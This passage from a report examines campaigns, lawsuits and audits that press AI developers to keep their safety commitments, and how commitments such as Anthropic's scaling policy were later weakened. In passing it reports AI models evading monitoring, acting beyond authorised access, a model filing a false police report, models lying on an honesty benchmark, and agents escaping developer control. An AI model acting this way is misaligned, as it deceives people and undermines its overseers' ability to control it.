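| Pressure through business customers | Hundreds of commitments from manufacturers and distributors (D) | Less important, because shoppers know the brands (A) | Possible, but buyers can't easily compare safety (A) |
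| Visibility of harm | Activists can film caged hens (D) | Factories can falsify records (D) | Some incidents are public (D); the worst harms are forecasts (A) |
| Standard to demand | Cage-free eggs by a set date (D) | Minimum wages and building repairs (D) | Minimum standards due in January 2027 (D) |
| State interest | Some governments ban cages (D) | Indonesia raised its minimum wage but enforced it poorly (D) | Some governments regulate developers (D); they may also want them to stay ahead (A) |
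| Executives' concern about the harm | Seldom central to the business (A) | Seldom central to the business (A) | Several publicly call for slower progress (D) |
| Leverage of the company's own staff | Weak (A) | Weak at head office (A) | Stronger in recruitment, mainly on Amodei's word (A) |

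## Campaigns by watchdog groups against AI developers

Few advocacy groups have yet asked a named AI developer to adopt or keep a specific safety policy, so nobody can calculate a success rate like the one King calculated for boycotts. The evidence comes from individual cases. If events can be dated precisely enough, a case history can show that a company responded, and whether campaigners, journalists or regulators were the most likely cause. It can also rule out claims that a campaign caused something that happened before the campaign began. As with boycotts, the record favours campaigns that got publicity and may omit companies that gave in quietly.

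### The Midas Project and Cognition

Johnston founded The Midas Project in early 2024 to run the kind of corporate pressure campaign against AI developers that The Humane League had run on behalf of hens. He thought regulation was the best remedy for AI risks but was coming too slowly. In his view, activists had either dismissed companies' own safety policies as public relations or demanded a worldwide halt to AI development. He wanted to single out the least responsible companies and press them to catch up with the rest of the industry.

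Johnston's *Announcing The Midas Project* (June 2024) named Cognition as the group's first major target. Cognition, a start-up less than a year old and valued at $2 billion, was developing Devin, an AI agent that browses the web and writes and runs code. Johnston said the company made high-risk systems, was far behind on safety and was too small to ignore a campaign. He expected campaigns against larger companies to take more resources to win. Animal-welfare groups had started by getting local restaurants to stop serving foie gras, and only later took on McDonald's.

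A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Cognition didn't seem to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It appeared to add software to other companies' models and perhaps train them a little further. The commenter expected much of the danger from scheming AI to come from the models that large developers use internally for AI research, and thought start-ups like Cognition would probably be bought or become irrelevant as those developers built their own research agents. The commenter was also unsure whether faster progress on the software around models was good or bad for safety.

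Johnston largely agreed that foundation model developers mattered more, but wanted to build a reputation and a supporter base before taking them on. That makes sense if each victory makes the next threat more credible. But a concession from Cognition would have changed little by itself. Nearly all the leading developers had already published or announced the kind of policy the group was asking for, so the concession would have given them no new reason to improve.

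The Midas Project demanded that Cognition publish an industry-standard policy for evaluating the risks of its products. After emailing the company and receiving no reply, it launched a petition, asked supporters to post about Cognition on social media, and gave volunteers lists of people to email and call.

Cognition responded by releasing an acceptable use policy, according to a funding appeal The Midas Project posted later that year. Such a policy restricts how customers may use a product, whereas campaigners had asked how the company would test the product itself. Software companies routinely publish these policies, and Cognition might well have needed one anyway as it took on customers. Johnston counted the policy as a response to the campaign but called the campaign's track record weak.

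He put this down to the group's small size and lack of reputation. It had spent less than $25,000, and Johnston was its only full-time employee. About 60 people used its online platform for activists. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and some other funders had said that such adversarial work carried too much legal and reputational risk. Johnston suspected that companies ignore threats to their reputation until a campaign reaches a critical mass. One failed campaign can't show whether he was right or whether Cognition's customers simply didn't care about safety policies.

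Another commenter questioned the group's own transparency, pointing out that its website didn't say who worked there or who funded it, so visitors couldn't tell whether one of Cognition's competitors ran it. Johnston replied that campaigning nonprofits seldom list their staff, that the group's annual filings would be public, and that contributors needed privacy because the work could make powerful enemies. OpenAI later subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project.

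The Midas Project now refuses money from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders. The rule doesn't explicitly cover ordinary employees or outside investors, though the group says it may decline any gift that could compromise its independence. It still depends on donations and says most of its campaigners are unpaid volunteers. Much of its work is now monitoring developers, through trackers of their commitments and the OpenAI Files, a collection of documents about OpenAI.

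### PauseAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro

PauseAI, an activist group whose board included Johnston in 2024, directly targeted Google, one of the largest developers. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. In the Seoul commitments, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped to test them.

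xAI's record was worse than Google's. By August it had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies and had focused on Google because it was close by. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, where PauseAI could gather a crowd outside and British politicians were likely to take an interest.

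In PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, the group set out three demands:

1. Google should count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it.
2. It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
3. It should say, for each release, which government agencies and outside groups tested the model, and when.

Outsiders could check all three, and none would stop Google from releasing anything. However, PauseAI states that its ultimate goal is a moratorium on frontier AI development. A larger demand was therefore sure to follow, which gave Google the reason to resist that Baron and Diermeier describe.

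PauseAI protested outside the London office on 30 June. The group called it its biggest protest yet, but turnout was modest, given that a later record, in February 2026, was about 300 people. Members then emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter from 60 MPs and peers to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused the company of breaking its promises and repeated the three demands.

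| Date in 2025 | Google | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card | |
| 3 April | Says the release is "experimental" and a card will follow | |
| 9 April | | Press reports an apparent breach of commitments |
| 16 April | Publishes a card with a brief section on safety tests | |
| 28 April | Adds a 17-page document on specific evaluations | |
| May | Says a longer report will come with the final version | |
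| Late June | Appears to publish the longer report | |
| 30 June | | PauseAI protests in London |
| 29 August | Says who tested the model | PauseAI publishes the parliamentarians' letter |

Google published the April documents two months before PauseAI's protest, so the protest can't have caused them. Press coverage is a more likely cause. Fortune (2025) had reported that the missing model card also went against Google's White House commitments, though Google had already said it would publish one. Google released the longer report around the time of the protest but had announced it in May.

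Google did not agree to any of the three demands. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson told reporters the company was keeping its public commitments. Google did tell TIME that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and to outside groups including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had previously not answered a journalist who asked whether governments were involved. The disclosure met part of the third demand, but for one model only.

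The campaign probably deserves some credit for that disclosure, because PauseAI gave the letter exclusively to TIME, which then questioned Google. The answer also strengthened the campaigners' case, because Google acknowledged that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, too late for its findings to affect the decision to release it.

It is less clear that publishing late broke the Seoul commitments. Companies had promised to report publicly but had set no deadline, so Google could argue that a document published in April was enough. Its claim that the release was experimental was weaker, since it had offered the model to all its free users within days. Google's silence on government testing was the clearest breach, because companies had promised to explain such involvement. PauseAI's first two demands would have removed the ambiguity over timing, but Google didn't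 accept them.

### The Midas Project and OpenAI under California law

PauseAI could threaten Google with little more than embarrassment. In 2026 The Midas Project could add a legal threat, because California's SB 53 had made large developers' safety frameworks binding. It used the law against OpenAI twice, each time because the company appeared to have broken its own rules.

The first case concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, treated the model as highly capable in biology. It was also the first model that OpenAI placed in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards. It wanted the company to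 follow its framework or, if the wording was unclear, to fix the wording before a release.

The pressure came from news coverage and the prospect of fines. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

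OpenAI had already included its narrower reading in the safety report it released with the model, so the clarification was not a concession to the campaign. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute shows that a rule can be hard to enforce when the company wrote it and it depends on a capability nobody can measure well.

In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The document is more likely a response to European law than a delayed response to The Midas Project. The four categories match those in the European Union's Code of Practice, and OpenAI says the document explains how its practices fit particular regulatory requirements.

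Whatever its origin, the new framework gave the group a commitment that was much easier to check, because checking it didn't require interpreting the word "autonomy". OpenAI had said it would assign each new model a tier from one to three in every category. By September it had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. It could conceivably have assigned tiers privately. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year.

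OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, but that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does address the subject. It reports tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope, and acknowledges that the model can sometimes evade monitoring when told to. But these results don't show which tier the model belongs in, and therefore which safeguards OpenAI must apply. OpenAI logged six changes to the card between 9 and 29 September, none of which added the tiers.

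Neither complaint had visibly changed OpenAI's conduct by then. Part of the reason may be that the fines are small, at most $3 million for three violations. Publishing a tier would cost little, but a high tier could commit OpenAI to expensive safeguards, and adding tiers late might look like an admission that it had broken the law.

The state did act against OpenAI that autumn, but over the Hugging Face hack. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with the hack and accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate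 safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The Midas Project's complaints may have made officials more alert to OpenAI's promises, but the hack is enough to explain the lawsuit. The lawsuit will also make it harder to tell whether the complaints contributed to any later change at OpenAI, such as a decision to start publishing tiers.

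### A lawsuit against five developers

Four nonprofits went further on 12 November. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, every signatory of the Joint Commitment except the chipmaker Nvidia. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a long-established consumer advocacy group, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. They want to stop the companies from developing advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. This would be a substantive constraint and a much greater burden on the companies than publishing a report or a risk tier.

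The groups are asking the San Francisco Superior Court for an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets judges order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on incidents from the previous few months, including an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police.

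An order binding all five developers would make them less afraid of falling behind one another, though it wouldn't restrain a developer outside the case. The five will probably still fight hard against it.

The suit is too recent to judge by its results. If a defendant tightens its testing in the next few months, it will be difficult to tell whether the suit was the cause, because all five have already promised outside audits under the Joint Commitment and OpenAI is also defending itself against the attorney general. The clearest sign that the suit had worked would be a court order or settlement with terms that no developer had already promised.

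## Audits of whether AI developers keep their safety commitments

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework after comparing one clause with one release. Several groups have made the same comparison for many promises and companies. They have had to work mainly from documents that AI developers chose to publish, whereas a factory auditor can visit the factory.

### Turning a promise into a score

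An auditor first splits a promise into yes-or-no criteria. In the White House commitments, for example, companies promised to protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits this promise into three criteria: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The auditor then searches the company's public documents, awards a point for each criterion the documents show the company has met, and calculates the percentage of points earned.

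The researchers presented their study at AIES, an academic conference on AI and ethics. They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 criteria and scored all 16 companies on each one. They gathered evidence up to 31 December 2024 and counted only what the companies had published themselves, not leaks or press reports.

Two researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363 (75.6 percent). The whole team settled the other 117 through discussion. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the scores depended a good deal on judgement. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as the one to protect children. Meta received that point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

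The average score was 54 percent in the published abstract and 53.3 percent in the detailed results. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, with 13.3 percent.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The detailed results put the average at 22.9 percent, but 17 percent fits the individual scores.) A company that scored zero may still protect its weights but not say how, because describing its defences would help thieves, and some of the companies hardly develop models at all. Companies did best on marking AI-made audio and images, with an average of 92.2 percent, partly because those that make no audio or images got the points automatically.

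The overall percentage also depends on how many criteria each promise contains. Public reporting has seven and weight security has three, so a company could do nothing to protect its weights and still score 90 percent.

Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. The members include the largest developers, and their higher average may mean that they keep more of their commitments or only that they employ more people to write about them.

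### Grades for the Seoul commitments and for whole companies

The companies that made the Seoul commitments had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded all 16 original signatories. Ten companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly met every part of the commitment. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade, and six companies got an F. The grades cover the quality of each policy as well as whether it exists, so they involve more opinion than a check of who met the deadline.

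METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made the simpler check of whether companies published a policy at all. Four more companies had joined the commitments by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counts 12 companies with published policies. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also from METR, lists six signatories that had published nothing. They included Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which both still lacked a full framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Of the other signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The missing policies are the clearest compliance gap in these audits, because anyone can see whether a company has published a document.

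The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices, including many they never promised to adopt. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action against the dangers of advanced AI. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, who could weigh the indicators as they liked, then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

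| Developer | White House study, evidence to December 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Index score (A = 4.0) | Change since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | 2.66 | None |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | 2.28 | Down from C+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | 76.7% | C | 2.01 | None |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | 1.32 | Up from D |
| Z.ai | Not a signatory | D- | 0.88 | Down from D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signatory | D- | 0.87 | None |
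| xAI | Not a signatory | F | 0.65 | Down from D |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | F | 0.47 | Down from D |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | F | 0.33 | First time graded |

Small differences between these grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. In an area graded by four experts, a mark one full letter higher from one of them would have raised OpenAI's overall score by 0.04, enough to keep its C+. Five of the nine companies are within 0.05 of a different grade.

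The indicators also reflect the institute's views. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company filled in the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the experts share significant concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need. A panel chosen by Mistral would probably have ranked the companies differently, but it would have found the missing framework hard to justify.

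### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to developers' safety policies and apparent violations of them. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote on the group's behalf, describes three disputed releases listed on the dashboard.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerns a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each dangerous capability, the table lists a threshold, the harm that could follow, and the safeguards OpenAI will require. The safeguards for high cybersecurity capability include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" (heavy use of the model inside OpenAI), and the table attaches no condition to this requirement. But the same row's description of the harm mentions a model escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly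 the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction.

OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. The two sides largely agree about what OpenAI did but disagree about what its rule required. OpenAI reads the rule as covering only models that also have long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this in a later version.

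The wording favours the critics, but not overwhelmingly. A second table in the framework already proposes a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a high capability in any category, so the cybersecurity clause would add little if OpenAI's reading were right. However, that table lists only "potential" responses, and the clause might exist to make one of them a firm requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier summary by an outside commentator, said that high cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards.

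OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy is also open to question. In the same system card, OpenAI reported that US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This evidence is inconclusive because experts had set the tasks.

The argument resumed after the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's models reportedly worked on their own for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Johnston said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Several experts thought the models had also reached the higher "critical" threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards.

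Johnston agreed that this was the plain reading but thought it could be disputed, because the threshold mentions finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it wasn't clear that the flaws in this attack qualified. But under the framework, a model also counts as "critical" if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold, and promised a technical report.

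The legal position has changed since the first dispute. In May, OpenAI named its new Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's law and said the Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires. If OpenAI now violates only the Preparedness Framework, it may be breaking a commitment without breaking the law.

A company that fully follows the older framework may still not have promised much. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees their decisions. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue for the claim in the title.

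### Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

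The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. The group inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that people had therefore used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

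This case is weaker than the one against OpenAI. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish which model Deep Think was using. The benchmark comparison may also exaggerate the improvement, because Deep Think spends more computing time on each problem than the standard model does. But the clause as quoted depends on how much performance improves, whatever the reason, and an improvement of more than 50 points is hard to call immaterial.

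Google's best defence is that the clause promises evaluations and doesn't mention publishing them. If Google ran additional tests before the release, it may have kept its promise in full, but outsiders have no way to check. Google weakened its own defence by first saying that the old evaluations were enough and mentioning new ones only when the group asked again.

### xAI's Grok Code Fast 1

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, about six months late. According to Gallagher, it set a numerical limit: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will say things it has elsewhere indicated are false.

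A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, with a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. This argument has some merit, because MASK tests models by pressuring them to lie in conversation, and a programmer may never do that. But Gallagher's account of the limit includes no exception for coding models. The Midas Project also argued that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf than when it only answers questions.

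Of the three cases, this looks most like a broken promise, because the company set a numerical limit and its model exceeded it. The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view of xAI in 2026, when it found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### What the scores measure

The xAI case also shows that judging companies by their documents gives those that don't want to be caught a reason to write vaguely and publish little. xAI's breach was easy to show because its policy contained a number. If the framework had promised only to take honesty seriously, nobody could have shown a breach.

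A score based on published documents can also rank companies wrongly. Suppose one company has met 24 of 30 criteria but published evidence for only 15, while another has met 18 and published evidence for all of them. The first scores 50 percent and the second 60 percent, although the first has kept more of its promises. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without saying so. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

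Audits can also credit a company for something it hasn't done, since researchers usually can't check whether what a company has published is true. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues did reject some claims. For instance, they gave Salesforce no point for its scheme rewarding people who report security flaws, because the company didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Such close reading doesn't help when a company makes a specific claim that is false.

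Another approach is to test the models themselves. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around refusals. A company can't raise its score by writing a better policy. But the test covers only one kind of behaviour, and it can't show whether a company guards its weights or would delay a release when its framework calls for it.

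None of these scores shows that a promise changed a company's behavior. For example, all 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models can do, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers.

### Whether poor scores change companies

The Future of Life Institute says its AI Safety Index is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its grades give little sign that this pressure is working. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, one improved, three stayed the same and four got worse, though the editions aren't perfectly comparable because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened earlier promises to pause development, Anthropic by revising its policy in February 2026. Still, the companies might have done worse without the index.

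Meta, the one company that improved, had published a more detailed safety framework. The institute notes that several developers did this as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the law is at least as likely to have prompted Meta's framework as its earlier D grade. The law is also at least as likely as public criticism to have prompted xAI's fuller framework of August 2025. xAI published it six months after The Midas Project publicly criticised the company, but in the same month that the European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect.

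xAI's next move is more intriguing. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a MASK rate of 49 percent, just inside its limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", apparently a slip for dishonesty.) xAI may have worked to bring the model under the threshold, perhaps because of the criticism. If so, it could have made the model more honest in general or only better at this test. It could also be a coincidence.

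Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them had filled it in, whereas few had shown interest at first. This suggests that some companies care about their grades, but answering a survey takes much less effort than changing how they test models. For the first time since the index began, xAI, whose grade fell to an F, did not respond.

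Scores may have more effect on campaigners than on the companies. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's 2024 study of an older index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on how well they respect users' rights. Kogen read the organisers' internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others. Kogen found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could adapt to their own purposes.

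## How safety commitments spread among developers and were later weakened

Watchdog groups' scores have had little visible effect on AI developers, but developers react to one another. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

### How the frameworks spread

| Date | Developer | Events close in time |
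|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | White House commitments in July; UK summit due in November |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Three months after Anthropic, about six weeks after the UK summit |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Four days before the Seoul summit |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic | Shortly after Seoul |
| Early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia; xAI in draft | Seoul deadline of 10 February |
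| August 2025 | xAI (fuller version) | European rules take effect |

No pressure campaign seems to have produced the first framework. The Midas Project did not exist yet, and the best-known public demand of 2023, made in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, was for a six-month pause in training. The idea of a framework came from METR and from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy and later joined the company. They offered it as advice, without threats. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so they probably needed little persuading.

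Anthropic (2026) says it hoped to start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI may plausibly have been imitating Anthropic, but it announced that it was writing such a policy in late October 2023, a week before a summit for which the British government had asked developers to set out their safety policies. Google DeepMind took eight months and published its framework just before the Seoul summit, so that summit explains the timing better than Anthropic's example.

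The Seoul deadline's effect is clearest in February 2025. Most of the early-2025 group published in the ten days before it, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Governments set the deadline, but Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Campaigners played a smaller part. The Midas Project released its grades nine days after the deadline, so they could have influenced publication only if companies expected a bad grade. Expected regulation probably mattered less then than it did later, because California's governor had vetoed an earlier safety bill in September 2024 and the European code was still a draft.

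The frameworks then became a basis for legislation. Gallagher argues that lawmakers in California and New York could pass laws only by building on what the industry already did. If so, the first framework may have had its largest effect through the laws that copied it. Anthropic complied with California's law through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic's more demanding policy stayed voluntary, and the company could still rewrite it.

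### Small changes before the large one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several earlier changes that loosened the policy. In October 2024 the company extended the longest interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before it had models that needed them.

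On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for level 3 so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied level 3 to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that the standard mainly addresses misuse by large numbers of people, which an employee who steals the weights is unlikely to cause. That may be right, but changing the standard so soon before it first applied invites suspicion.

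### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that central commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't commit to alone.

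Anthropic kept its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Under the old policy, more capable models would have required protection of their weights against theft by most state-backed hackers. Anthropic now only recommends this protection to the industry. In exchange, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a public Roadmap of safety goals, which the policy says "are not hard commitments". Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model is extremely capable and the report is heavily redacted.

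Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI. And the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. On this last point, it cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

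Semafor quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulators.

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had argued for it for about a year. He never saw a voluntary pause by one company as the purpose of these policies. He thinks they work best when they set ambitious but achievable goals, because staff then organise around those goals. He also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, so staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think their conclusions were unreasonable.

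This is a good argument against letting a company judge whether it has crossed its own thresholds when the answer could cost it billions, but a weaker one for removing the consequence of crossing them. An outside judge would also have relieved the pressure on staff, though in early 2026 no organisation had the standing to act as one.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and notes that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when the company made its original commitments. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding, although a footnote had always allowed exceptions. They point out that a pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, whereas a Risk Report explaining why it went ahead will get much less attention. They also ask why Anthropic didn't make less demanding promises,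 such as requiring its board to approve the release of very capable models, or campaign harder for the regulation it says is necessary.

Even so, the two researchers came to accept the new policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would abandon in a crisis. Gallagher is more critical, and quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

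The old policy did change Anthropic's conduct while compliance was affordable. The company says that, to meet level 3, it developed better filters against weapons-related requests at a reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise before the most expensive levels applied. Egg buyers also backed away from commitments by removing deadlines from their websites, but Anthropic announced and explained its change.

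### Clauses that depend on competitors

Before version 3.0, some developers' policies already had clauses that made their safeguards depend on what others do. Anthropic's original policy contained a narrow clause of this kind, and other developers added their own in 2025.

| Policy | When competitors' conduct matters | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
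| Anthropic, October 2024 | A competitor reaches or is about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, while pressing the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others in the field don't adopt similar protocols | Google may not adopt its own |
| Meta, February 2025 | Other tools already make the same harm possible | The risk may not count towards Meta's threshold |
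| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Anthropic will delay until its own are strong enough |

OpenAI's clause is the most careful of those that permit loosening. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. Google's clause has no comparable list of conditions.

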